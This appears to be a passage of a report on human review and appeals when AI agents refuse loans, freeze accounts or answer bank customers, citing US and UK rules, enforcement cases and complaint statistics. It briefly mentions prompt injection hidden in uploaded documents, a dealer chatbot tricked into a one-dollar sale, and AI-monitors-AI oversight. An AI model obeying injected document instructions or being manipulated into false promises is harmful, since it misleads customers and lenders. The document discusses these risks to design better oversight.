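Lenders have reason to be wary of new evidence, because an applicant can use a language model to forge a convincing contract in seconds, and a review open to every new fact could become a second application. The courier's reviewer can check the contract against six months of payments or ask the firm that signed it. The lender can also limit the review to facts that were true on the day of the refusal. A contract from last year would then count, but a raise received after the refusal would go into a new application. A phone call to the applicant helps with both problems, and not making one counted against Uber. No lending experiment has tested how much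 an applicant's new documents help.

Reviewers need different powers for different objections. They should be able to correct any factual error without asking permission, because they can check facts against records. When the facts are correct but the applicant disputes the judgement, the lender can let reviewers approve loans up to a certain size. The lender has good reasons not to let reviewers make exceptions to its rules, since an exception for a persuasive applicant is unfair to the next one with the same finances, and exceptions that favor one group can be unlawful discrimination.

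Correcting a fact isn't enough if the agent then decides again. Suppose the reviewer changes the courier's income to $4,000 and sends the file back, and the agent now refuses the loan for "irregular income". The reviewer has only supplied an input. The ICO doesn't count that as involvement in the original decision, and it shouldn't count as a review either. If the lender uses a fixed rule, the reviewer can apply the 40% limit to the corrected figure and approve the loan, but if an agent judges the whole file, the reviewer has to be able to overrule its second decision as well as its first.

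Reviewers with formal authority to reverse a decision may also fail to use it under pressure. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, the ICO wanted reviewers to feel confident that they wouldn't be penalized for overriding a system. If a customer defaults after a reviewer reverses a refusal, the lender could charge the loss to a shared budget instead of counting it against the reviewer. Reviewers might then approve applications too easily, so a senior colleague should recheck some of the refusals each reviewer upheld and some of those they reversed.

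Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons is one way to make them actually review the case. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people doing simulated flight tasks made fewer errors from trusting an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The experiment didn't involve written reasons or lending, but a reviewer who must name the documents they opened and the figure they reached is accountable in much the same way.

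Writing out reasons takes time, and a language model may write a clearer letter than a tired underwriter. The model can therefore write the letter, but only from findings the reviewer has already recorded. If it drafts the findings too, the lender gets a polished account of a review that may not have happened. A useful letter to the courier would give the income figure the reviewer reached, answer the point about the app deposits and, if the refusal stands, say where to complain next.

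### By when

Under the ICO's draft, a firm must act on a request within a month and can take two more months if the case is complex. British firms have eight weeks to answer most complaints.

A short deadline makes a reversal more useful, but it can also push reviewers toward accepting the agent's answer. A month is a long time for a courier who needs the car for work, while checking one income figure takes less than an hour. The lender could therefore promise an answer within three working days when the applicant disputes a fact and attaches the documents, and allow longer for questions of judgement. If the lender misses the date, the case should go to a manager with the power to decide it, because otherwise the lender gains from the delay. No experiment has compared deadlines for reviewing loan refusals, so a lender would have to choose one and see whether reversals fall when it shortens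 the deadline.

### Fifty seconds or seventeen minutes

Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applications a day and employs four reviewers, who each have seven hours a day to review refusals. Together they have 1,680 minutes.

| What they check each day | Cases | Time per case | Reviewers needed for 17 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 50 seconds | 80 |
| Appeals from 15% of refused applicants | 300 | 5 minutes 36 seconds | 12 |
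| Appeals from 5% | 100 | 16 minutes 48 seconds | 4 |

A reviewer with 17 minutes can read the objection, check the disputed figure and write down a finding, but one with 50 seconds can only read a summary and click. A lender that staffs approval for 50-second reviews is choosing to rubber-stamp decisions, regardless of its written policy.

Even the staffing in the bottom row is too tight, because appeals don't arrive at a steady 100 a day and a team with no spare time never clears the backlog from a busy Monday. If four reviewers plan to fill only 80% of their time, they have about 13 minutes per case. Appeals could also increase quickly, since applicants can now ask a chatbot to write them. The lender has to hire enough reviewers for the number of people who would appeal if it were easy, because otherwise it could stay within its budget by making appeals hard.

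Reviewing only appeals misses wrongly refused people who never object. It also skews what the lender learns, because applicants mostly report mistakes they can see, such as a wrong income figure. An applicant whose name influenced the agent has no visible mistake to report. With this approach, nobody meaningfully examines refusals before the lender issues them, so an EU or UK lender has to meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions.

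When a reviewer finds that the agent treated a courier's pay from one app as a transfer, the lender can search its saved deposit lists for the same app and reopen every refusal the error caused. One appeal could then help dozens of people who never appealed. The lender can also check some refusals that nobody contested. One extra reviewer, spending 14 minutes on each, could check 30 a day. These checks can uncover errors that applicants can't see, but the ICO doesn't accept them as a substitute for a review on request.

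### Three alternatives

A lender could instead limit what the agent may do alone, for example by having it ask a person about any deposit it can't classify with confidence. For the courier, one question about the app payments might have prevented the refusal without anyone having to object. This slows some decisions, and the agent won't ask about a deposit it has confidently misread. Requiring a person to approve every refusal would bring back the 50-second check, because there are 2,000 refusals a day.

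A second model could check all 2,000 refusals. Suppose 40 are wrong, and the checker catches 30 of them but also flags 3% of the correct ones. Reviewers would receive 89 more files a day, about a third of them with a real mistake. With 100 appeals as well, they would have under nine minutes per case unless the lender hired four more people. Hiring them might be worth the money, because the checker would find mistakes that affect people who never appeal.

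The weakness is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. A checker that reads only the first agent's summary would do worse, because the summary leaves out the courier's $800. The checker should read the original statements and work out the income itself, without seeing the first agent's figure.

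The third option is a fully automated second look. The courier uploads the contract, a system reads it together with the statements, and the lender answers within minutes. This is faster than human review and has no queue. It also avoids the risk that a human reviewer might uphold a denial for fear of losing their job if the loan goes bad. But the system could misread the deposits in the same way as before, and someone could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document. It also wouldn't satisfy a legal right to human intervention.

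Automated review works better as a first stage than as a replacement for human review. After checking the documents for fraud, the lender could let the system reverse refusals up to a certain loan size and send every refusal it would uphold to a person. Clear mistakes would then be fixed the same day, and reviewers would have more time for the remaining cases. Those cases would be harder, so reviewers shouldn't take the system's failure to reverse a refusal as a sign that the refusal was right.

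### The argument that review cannot scale

Supervisors now accept that people can't watch everything agents do. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft describes six kinds of oversight and favors "human-in-command" for agents, in which people set limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each decision. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, this is because an agent can take hundreds of steps toward a goal and make a mistake at any of them, so another AI may have to monitor the steps and alert people when something starts to go wrong. Some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar idea, which their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

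Lenders can also argue that applicants benefit from fast decisions. Allica's customers get an answer in minutes, and a human check on every case would take that away. People also make mistakes, as the car lender's underwriters did on complex loans.

These arguments are right about monitoring each step, and mostly right about approving each refusal, but they don't apply to appeals. Four reviewers work 28 hours a day in total. If the agent saves even one hour of staff time on each of the 2,000 applications refused daily, reviewing the appeals takes 1.4% of the time saved. The share is larger for a credit card issuer whose scoring model was already refusing people in seconds, because an agent saves it little time. But that issuer has been saving underwriters' time for years, and the number of appeals it receives depends partly on how often it is wrong.

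The Board's draft asks for human approval, or two separate authorisations, when an agent moves more than a set amount of money. In October the Board called for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask a person, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. Lenders should check whose risk a trigger measures. A refusal puts none of the bank's money at risk, so a threshold based on the bank's losses would send large payments to human review but no refusals. A trigger that protected applicants would depend on how much a refusal would harm them and how uncertain the agent's figures are.

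### Reviewing the rule itself

All of these designs check whether the lender applied its rules correctly. An applicant like Mei Lau, who accepts the bank's arithmetic but objects to its 90-day notice rule, needs an answer from whoever wrote the rule.

The ICO's draft supports this division. It gives the example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. When the till rejects a card, it is only applying the shop's decision. A lender could similarly argue that a refusal under its 40% limit isn't an automated decision. The argument fails if an agent worked out the income, because sorting deposits involves evaluating the applicant's data. It is more plausible when the inputs are undisputed, but then the lender has admitted that a person chose the rule, and that person should be able to defend it.

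A reviewer therefore needs a way to reach the policy's owner without having to know the right colleague. The lender can build this into the review form. If the reviewer ticks "the rule was applied correctly, but the applicant disputes the rule", the form goes to a named owner with the rule's version, the objection and the applicant's evidence. The owner has a set time, say 30 days, to give the reason for the rule, make an exception open to everyone in the same position, or change the rule. The applicant gets the answer in writing. If the rule changes, the lender reopens the refusals that depended on it.

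One objection seldom shows that a rule is bad, and a policy team that had to defend its rules again every week would get little else done. The software can group objections to the same rule so that the rule's owner can answer 40 people at once. Suspected discrimination should go straight to the compliance department without waiting for similar objections.

Grouping objections also shows the owner where to look for evidence. Lenders usually have no repayment data on people their rules exclude. If 40 applicants a month object that the bank ignores their retainer income, the owner could approve a limited number of such loans, cap the possible loss, and compare defaults with those of salaried borrowers. If defaults are no higher, the bank could drop the rule. Otherwise, it could cite the results when it declines the next applicant.

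## Frozen accounts, disputed payments and requests for hardship help

A refused applicant still has their own money while the lender reconsiders, but a bank's mistake can cut a customer off from theirs. Suppose the fraud-monitoring agent at the courier's bank mistakes deposits from the payment app for stolen money and freezes the account on a Friday evening. By Monday the courier can't buy the fuel they need to work, and the rent payment has failed. The bank won't say what looked suspicious. The courier complains through the bank's chat window, where another agent answers but can't lift the freeze.

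US federal rules treat three common servicing problems very differently.

| | Disputed electronic payment | Mortgage modification refused | Account frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written, with the bank's documents on request | Specific reasons in writing | None guaranteed |
| Deadline | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days if the bank returns the money provisionally | 30 days, plus 30 for an appeal | None |
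| In the meantime | The customer may have the money back | The servicer generally can't sell the home | The money stays frozen |
| Second look | None if the first investigation followed the rules | Appeal to different staff | None guaranteed |

### A disputed electronic payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit card payments, cash machine withdrawals, direct deposits and most payment-app transfers. If the courier finds a $900 transfer they didn't make, the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* sets out what happens next.

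1. The courier reports the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. A phone call is enough. The bank may ask for written confirmation, but it has to start investigating without it.
2. The bank has 10 business days to decide, or 20 if the transfer took place within 30 days of the account's first deposit.
3. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days from the report, or 90 for debit card purchases, transfers from abroad and new accounts. It must first put the $900 back provisionally, with any interest, and let the courier spend it. It can hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe that someone made the transfer without permission.
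4. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. Either way, it reports the result within three business days of finishing.
5. If it finds no error, it explains its findings in writing and gives the courier copies of the documents it relied on if the courier asks. When it takes back the provisional $900, it must keep paying the courier's checks and regular payments for five business days without overdraft charges.

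According to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), a bank must also treat a disputed transfer as unauthorised unless it can show that the customer authorised it. It can't reject a claim without a reasonable investigation, or make the customer file a police report before investigating. The courier had none of these protections when contesting the loan refusal. The main gap is scams in which a fraudster persuades customers to send the money themselves, because those transfers usually count as authorised.

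Regulation E doesn't require a person to investigate. An agent could do much of the work well, because the official commentary suggests checking the account's history and whether the payment fits where the customer lives and usually spends. But the deadline gives the bank a reason to reject claims quickly, because it never has to provide the credit if its agent finds "no error" on day nine.

Regulation E also provides no appeal. Once a bank has fully complied with the procedure, it has no further duty if the customer raises the same error again. If the courier later finds a hospital record showing that they were in surgery when someone used their card at a shop, the bank can ignore it unless its first investigation was inadequate. If the bank does ignore it, the courier would have to sue or complain to a regulator.

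Banks don't always meet even the clear requirements. Examiners have found some that went past 10 business days without providing provisional credit, provided it late or left out the interest, according to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. Benton suggests that compliance staff retest a sample of rejected claims to see whether the employee looked at all the relevant records and whether the findings met the burden of proof. A bank that uses an agent to investigate claims could do the same if it saves a record of what the agent opened.

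### Two companies that stopped investigating

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for several states on prepaid debit cards. Criminals were stealing benefits on a large scale, and many cardholders reported transactions they hadn't made. In autumn 2020 the bank replaced its investigations with an automated filter that checked each claim against a simple set of flags. If the filter flagged a claim, the bank rejected it and often froze the card. According to the CFPB's 2022 order, the bank also ran the filter on some claims it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back.

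The filter treated a report of fraud as evidence that the customer was the fraudster, which is the opposite of what Regulation E requires. People who lost their benefits had trouble reaching anyone who could help. KCAL News, cited by the National Consumer Law Center, reported in October 2020 that the bank had frozen the accounts of nearly 350,000 Californians. That figure includes some accounts that really were fraudulent, and it leaves out other states. In June 2021 a court ordered the bank to have more proof of fraud before freezing Californians' benefit accounts. The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank $225 million in 2022, and the CFPB expected customers to receive hundreds of millions more.

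Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, made it hard for customers to complain. The CFPB's order of January 2025 found that the phone number Block gave customers led to a recorded message telling them to use the app. Scammers took advantage of this by posing as Cash App's customer service. When customers reported unauthorised transfers, Block investigated poorly. It also told them to ask their own bank to reverse the payment, then contested the reversal when the bank tried.

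Block agreed to pay up to $120 million to customers and a $55 million penalty. The CFPB didn't announce how many people had lost money, but Cash App had tens of millions of users. The order also required Block to offer 24-hour live customer service, so it fixed the complaint channel as well as the paperwork, unlike the Massachusetts settlement over Earnest's loan refusals.

Neither case involved a language model agent. An agent would probably have done better than Bank of America's filter, because it could have read a cardholder's description of what happened and compared it with the transactions. But the bank used the filter to avoid the cost of investigating, and it could use an agent for the same purpose.

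### A refused mortgage modification

Regulation X gives homeowners the only federal appeal of its kind in consumer lending. Suppose a homeowner loses regular overtime, falls behind on the mortgage, and asks the servicer (the company that collects the payments) for a loan modification, which would permanently lower the payments. The servicer's agent averages a year of payslips and calculates a monthly income of $5,200, but the homeowner now earns $4,100.

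Once the application is complete, the servicer has 30 days to evaluate the homeowner for every available form of help. If it refuses a modification, the notice must give specific reasons and, according to the CFPB, tell the homeowner how to appeal and by when. Some servicers decide by calculating whether investors would lose more from changing the loan or from foreclosing. If the refusal is based on that calculation, the reasons must include the inputs, so the homeowner would see the $5,200 figure. The courier's lender made much the same mistake but had no duty to show its income figure.

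The homeowner has 14 days to appeal, as long as the application was complete at least 90 days before any foreclosure sale. Staff who didn't evaluate the application must review the appeal and answer within 30 days. They can include a supervisor who wasn't directly involved in the first decision. The servicer generally can't sell the home while the appeal is pending. The homeowner can't appeal again.

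If an agent made the first evaluation, a second agent probably could not hear the appeal, because "personnel" most likely means people. The rule was written before this question arose, however. A supervisor who chose the agent would seem to qualify despite the conflict of interest, since they took no part in evaluating this application.

The right to appeal under Regulation X covers only mortgages, and most small servicers are exempt. Homeowners cannot use it when a servicer refuses a short pause in payments or a repayment plan. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1024.41*, the servicer also decides how to evaluate the application in its "sole discretion", so the homeowner can insist on a proper procedure but not on a modification. A reviewer who corrects the income to $4,100 may still refuse the modification, perhaps because that income is too low to support even the reduced payment.

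The rule may soon change. In July 2026 the CFPB planned to issue a final rule on these procedures in August, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, but the agency doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Its 2024 proposal would have removed the concept of a complete application. The right to appeal currently begins with a complete application, so if the final rule followed that proposal, the CFPB would have to specify what else starts that right.

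### An account freeze

A customer with a frozen account has no procedure like these. The National Consumer Law Center says customers who complain often get no reasonable investigation, no conversation and no date for the return of their money. It has got some accounts released by complaining to the OCC or by contacting people it knows inside large banks, which few customers could do for themselves.

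If the Center is right that a freeze is an error under Regulation E, the courier could try to pay the rent from the frozen account and ask the bank why the payment failed. A request for information about a failed electronic transfer also counts as an error notice, so the bank would have 10 business days to investigate. The Center acknowledges that if the frozen money came from a check or a wire between banks, the procedure wouldn't apply until the customer attempted an electronic transfer and it failed.

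A freeze can even cancel the protection that Regulation E does give. Regulation E requires banks to give customers full use of a provisional credit during the investigation, but some customers told the Center that their bank had credited a disputed payment and then frozen the same money within hours. A bank could easily break this rule if its dispute and fraud systems don't share information.

Wells Fargo's 2022 settlement over wrongly frozen accounts shows how slow corrections can harm customers. When its automated filter found a suspicious deposit, the bank froze the whole account, although it could have acted in ways that hurt the customer less. The freezes lasted at least two weeks on average, and few households can go that long without money. The bank had to pay $160 million to more than a million people, an average of less than $160 each.

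A hold on the suspicious deposit alone would often have been enough. Suppose a customer has $1,200 in the account and deposits a $1,400 check that the filter flags. If the bank holds only the $1,400, it loses nothing even if the check is fake, and the customer can still pay the rent with the $1,200. The bank has to freeze the whole account if a thief has taken it over or if all the money in it comes from fraud victims, but it could still release deposits it can verify, such as wages from the same employer every month.

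Banks have a good reason to freeze an account before hearing from the customer. An instant payment leaves in seconds, and once a criminal has moved the money on, the victim rarely gets it back. If banks had to contact the customer first, they would mostly be giving thieves a warning. The dispute is over what happens after the freeze, so recourse doesn't need to slow the freeze itself. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to delay a payment they reasonably suspect is fraudulent by up to 72 extra hours, but they must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information would help the bank decide. That rule covers outgoing payments, not frozen accounts, but it shows that banks can act quickly against fraud while still having to meet a deadline and ask the customer for information.

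### Why banks won't give a reason

When a US bank detects a possible crime involving $5,000 or more, it must usually file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury within 30 days. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved about the report or to disclose information that would reveal its existence. Breaking the rule can be a crime. Secrecy keeps suspects from hiding money or destroying evidence, and it protects the employees who file the reports.

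Many banks go further and refuse to discuss the freeze at all, because a customer who hears the reason might guess that there is a report. The National Consumer Law Center argues that the law protects only the existence of the report, so the bank can describe the activity that worried it and let the customer respond. The Treasury's rule supports this reading, because under it the ban doesn't cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. The Center wants regulators to confirm this in published guidance, and to say that filing a report shouldn't by itself lead a bank to close the account.

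The banks' worry isn't empty, though. If a bank explained its freezes only when it hadn't filed a report, silence would tell a customer that it had. The bank can avoid this by sending the same kind of message after every freeze, whether or not it files anything:

"We have paused your account because of three deposits from a payment app on 4 and 5 May, totalling $1,140. Please tell us what they were for."

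The courier could answer this in a minute by sending the contract with the second firm. A money launderer would learn which deposits drew attention, but could have guessed that from the timing of the freeze, and would not learn the rule that caught them. The bank should leave out statements like "we flag accounts with three or more app deposits in 48 hours", which would teach criminals how to avoid the next freeze.

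If an agent writes these messages or answers questions about them, the bank should not give it access to any record of a report. The agent can't disclose a record it hasn't seen, however a customer phrases the question. It needs only the transactions, though the person who reviews the freeze may need the full file.

### Getting past the chatbot

*Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (CFPB, 2023) estimated that about 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that chatbots could trap people in loops of unhelpful answers and fail to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right.

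Regulation E makes that second failure a legal problem for the bank. A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* then requires it to have reasonable procedures for referring people who try another way. A chatbot that responds to "someone took $900 from my account" with tips on choosing a password hasn't made that referral. "Did my rent go out?" is an ordinary question, but "What is this $900 transfer?" may be a request for clarification that starts the 10-day clock. A language model can probably tell these apart better than the menus of 2022 could. When the question is in doubt, the safest design is for the agent to open a dispute, record the time and pass on the customer's own words.

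An agent can also answer at two in the morning, when staff can't, as soon as the courier finds the account frozen. It can collect the contract and payment records before a reviewer starts work. Letting it lift the freeze is riskier, because the thieves the freeze was meant to stop would also ask it to. The bank could allow it to release a small sum, say $200, to a customer who proves their identity, and have a person decide whether to release the rest.

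Customers in the EU have a firmer right to reach a person. Since June 2026, a directive on financial services sold at a distance has let consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In the US, the CFPB announced plans in 2024 for a rule that would let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button, but never issued it. Financial Services Perspectives reads the agency's 2026 plans as favouring mortgage deregulation over new consumer protections.

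### What the bank's agent promises

An agent can also harm a customer by promising something the bank won't honour. The best-known ruling concerns an airline, Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked its chatbot about fares for travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this.

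Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

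Two German courts have since refused to let companies blame their software. Later that month a court in Kiel held a business information service liable for automatically publishing a false report that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group. The German cases concerned statements about third parties, not promises to customers, and the Canadian tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, all three rulings went against the company, and a bank would be unwise to rely on Air Canada's argument.

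Suppose a loan servicer's agent tells a borrower that they can skip the March payment without penalty, but never records the agreement. The servicer charges a late fee and reports a missed payment to the credit bureau, and a year later another lender refuses the borrower a loan. To put this right, the servicer has to honour the skipped payment, refund the fee and correct the credit report. The borrower needs the transcript to prove what the agent wrote, so the servicer should send one automatically.

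The test in Moffatt's case wouldn't hold a bank to an absurd offer that someone tricked its agent into making, because nobody could reasonably rely on such an offer. In December 2023 a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him an SUV for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour this, and the test wouldn't have required it to. But a borrower can reasonably believe that a servicer will allow one skipped payment, since servicers often do.

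### When the customer has an agent too

Customers have begun to give their own AI agents access to their bank accounts, and banks are writing terms to avoid paying for those agents' mistakes. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking terms on 24 November 2026, making customers responsible for what the agents do, including their mistakes. Other large US banks tightened their terms at about the same time, while building their own AI assistants.

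PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking at these terms. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses onto customers. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

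The banks' position has some merit. The customer chose the agent and handed over the password, and the bank can't tell an instruction the customer wanted from one the agent misunderstood. Regulation E generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and hasn't told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. But an AI agent isn't a person, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply that rule to one. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, customers can't sign away the rights it gives them, so if the Act protects someone whose agent sent $5,000 instead of $500, the new terms can't remove that protection. The National Consumer Law Center wants the existing dispute rights to apply in full whenever an AI agent is involved.

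None of this should change the treatment of mistakes by the bank's own assistant. If the assistant sends $5,000 when the customer asked for $500, the bank has made an incorrect transfer, and the ordinary Regulation E procedure applies. To settle disputes of either kind, the bank needs to know who gave the instruction. It could issue separate credentials for outside agents, with a spending limit that the customer sets. Its records would then distinguish the customer's instructions from the agent's, and a misunderstanding could cost no more than the limit.

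## Measuring whether people get wrong decisions reversed

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications in a year and 500 of those refusals are wrong. Of the 500 people wrongly refused, 50 appeal and 20 win. The overturn rate for these appeals is 40%, which suggests that the reviewers are willing to contradict the agent, but the lender has corrected only 4% of its wrong refusals.

The 4% comes from multiplying two shares:

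share corrected = share of wrong decisions appealed × share reversed on appeal = 10% × 40% = 4%

Even perfect reviewers could correct no more than 10% of the wrong refusals, because 450 of the 500 wrongly refused people never appeal. Doubling the number of them who appeal would help as much as doubling the share who win, but it could make the lender look worse. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrongly refused people who appeal win, and 150 correctly refused people appeal and lose. The lender then reverses 20 of 200 appeals, or 10%. If it adds an appeal button to every refusal letter, 100 wrongly refused people and 700 others might appeal, and 40 would win. The lender would correct twice as many mistakes, but its overturn rate would fall to 5%.

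| Measure | In the example | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 50 of 500, or 10% | The lender has to estimate the 500 |
| Share reversed on appeal | 20 of 50, or 40% | Correct refusals don't belong in this figure |
| Time taken | 30 days for a typical winner | The clock should start at the refusal, not when a reviewer opens the file |
| Loss meanwhile | $200 a week for a courier who has to rent a car | People who give up also lose money |

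A lender can estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by having staff decide a random sample again. If they find 20 mistakes in 400 refusals, the best estimate for all 10,000 is 500, and the true number is probably between about 330 and 760. The lender has then corrected between 3% and 6% of its mistakes. This estimate is precise enough to show that appeals miss nearly all of the mistakes, but not to show whether a new appeal form has helped a little.

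### Reviewers who agree with the agent 98% of the time

The rate at which reviewers agree with an agent means little unless the lender knows how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 refusals, 20 of which are wrong. A careful reviewer reverses those 20 and agrees with the agent on the other 980, a rate of 98%. A reviewer who reverses only the refusals of the 20 applicants who wrote the angriest emails also agrees 98% of the time, but may not fix a single mistake. If 100 of the refusals had been wrong, a reviewer with the same agreement rate would have missed at least 80 of them.

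A lender can test whether reviewers catch wrong decisions by planting errors. It copies old files, changes the names, introduces a known mistake such as a misread deposit, and adds the copies to the reviewers' queue. A reviewer who barely checks the files will miss most of the mistakes. At 17 minutes a file, 50 planted files take about 14 hours to review. A reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 errors has a catch rate of 80%, but with so few files the true rate could be from about 67% to 89%.

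Planting errors involves deceiving staff, so the lender should tell them that it runs such tests, though not which files are fake. It should also use the results to improve the process before using them to punish anyone. No real applicant should get a planted mistake, and the lender has to add enough staff time that real appeals don't wait longer. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Reviewers may also become more alert than usual if, for example, one file in ten contains a planted error but only one in fifty contains a real one.

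A lender can find mistakes that nobody anticipated by having a second person decide cases again from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's. A senior colleague settles any disagreement. If the first reviewer reversed 2% of refusals and this blind check finds that 8% were wrong, the first reviewer missed most of the mistakes. Checking 200 files at half an hour each takes 100 hours, plus the senior colleague's time. The ethical problems are small, though another employee sees the applicant's finances. A lender that finds a wrong refusal this way has to correct it.

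Neither test shows whether the people refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to approve a random sample of people whose refusals its reviewers upheld, and compare their repayment with that of people whose refusals the reviewers reversed. If the reviewers can judge risk, the second group should repay more often. A lender that reverses only 20 refusals a year would need several years of data to see a difference.

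This is the most expensive test. If the lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default, as in the earlier example, lending to 200 people of whom 80% repay would cost it $100,000. The results also have to wait until the loans fall due. The ethical objection is stronger than the financial one, because some borrowers will default on loans the lender thought they couldn't afford, and that will damage their credit records. Rules on affordable lending may forbid some of these loans. The lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, choosing only people near the threshold, telling them about the test, and writing off defaults without reporting them to a credit bureau. Without the test, a lender could refuse good borrowers for years and not find out.

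### How many people complain, and how many win

In a 2024 British survey by the FCA, 24% of people who had a problem with a loan, credit card or similar agreement in the past year complained about it. The figure was the same for everyday bank accounts, but 13% for mortgages. Among those who had a credit problem and didn't complain, 46% thought nothing would happen if they did, and 33% thought the problem too trivial. The survey covered people who already had the product, so it left out refused applicants, who may complain even less because they have no account with the lender and can apply elsewhere.

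People who do complain to a British firm often win. Firms upheld 55.5% of the complaints they closed in the second half of 2025 and paid an average of £215 per upheld complaint, according to the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data* (2026). They closed 45% of complaints within three days and about 6% after more than eight weeks. The data exclude consumer credit complaints that firms report in separate returns, and cover everything from poor service to insurance claims.

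Few complaints reach the Financial Ombudsman Service. Firms received about 3.6 million in 2025, while the ombudsman received 214,600 in the year to March 2026. The ombudsman's total includes car finance and other credit that the firms' figure omits, so the share of complaints that reach it is below 6%. It found for the consumer in 30% of cases, down from 34% the year before, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

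The 30% is the share of cases in which the ombudsman changed the outcome in the consumer's favour after the firm had already had a chance to put things right. That makes it better evidence that firms' own reviews miss mistakes than the 55.5%, which comes from firms judging themselves. But it doesn't mean that firms get 30% of their decisions wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to take it to the ombudsman.

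The mix of cases also affects the rate. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of cases between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding complaints about commission on car loans, many of which were weak, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases in first quarter of 2026/27*. The service also reports that in 2024/25 it upheld about 37% of cases that consumers brought themselves and 27% of those from professional representatives. A lender comparing its overturn rate between years therefore has to compare the same kinds of complaint.

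The Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) still receives many complaints. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) reports that 74,900 of the 110,500 complaints in that half-year were about banking and credit. Few of the figures directly concern refusals. Of the 22,800 credit card complaints in 2025/26, 8,800 came from people who thought the lender should not have lent to them. A lender that overturns refusals too readily could receive more of these complaints.

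### What the CFPB's complaint data show

The US has no equivalent of the ombudsman for most of these disputes. The CFPB forwards a complaint to the company, which chooses how to classify its own answer. In 2025 the bureau received 6.6 million complaints, about twice as many as in 2024, and 88% of them were about credit reporting. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows how companies answered.

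| Product | Money paid | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | Under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit card | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking or savings account | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Car loan or lease | 2% | 6% | 88% |
| Personal loan | 3% | 4% | 86% |
| Mortgage | 2% | 3% | 91% |

A courier who complained to the CFPB about a car loan would therefore belong to a group in which about 8% got any relief. Nobody outside the company decides whether the other 92% deserved relief. Companies use the label "explanation only" for both correct refusals and wrong ones they defend, and the CFPB found that they sometimes chose it even when they had given relief.

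WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the money companies paid rose 12% from 2024 to 2025, to about $105 million, while complaints rose 108%. Payments per complaint therefore fell from roughly $29 to $16. Most of the new complaints concerned credit reports, where the usual remedy is a correction, so the drop does not necessarily mean companies became less generous. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, the CFPB blames part of the growth in complaints on AI tools and firms that dispute accurate entries.

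On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which it had made public since 2015, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). It also stopped publishing charts of the data. The CFPB argues that the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unfair to companies' reputations. It will keep collecting complaints and sharing them with other regulators, and has moved the old accounts to its public records reading room.

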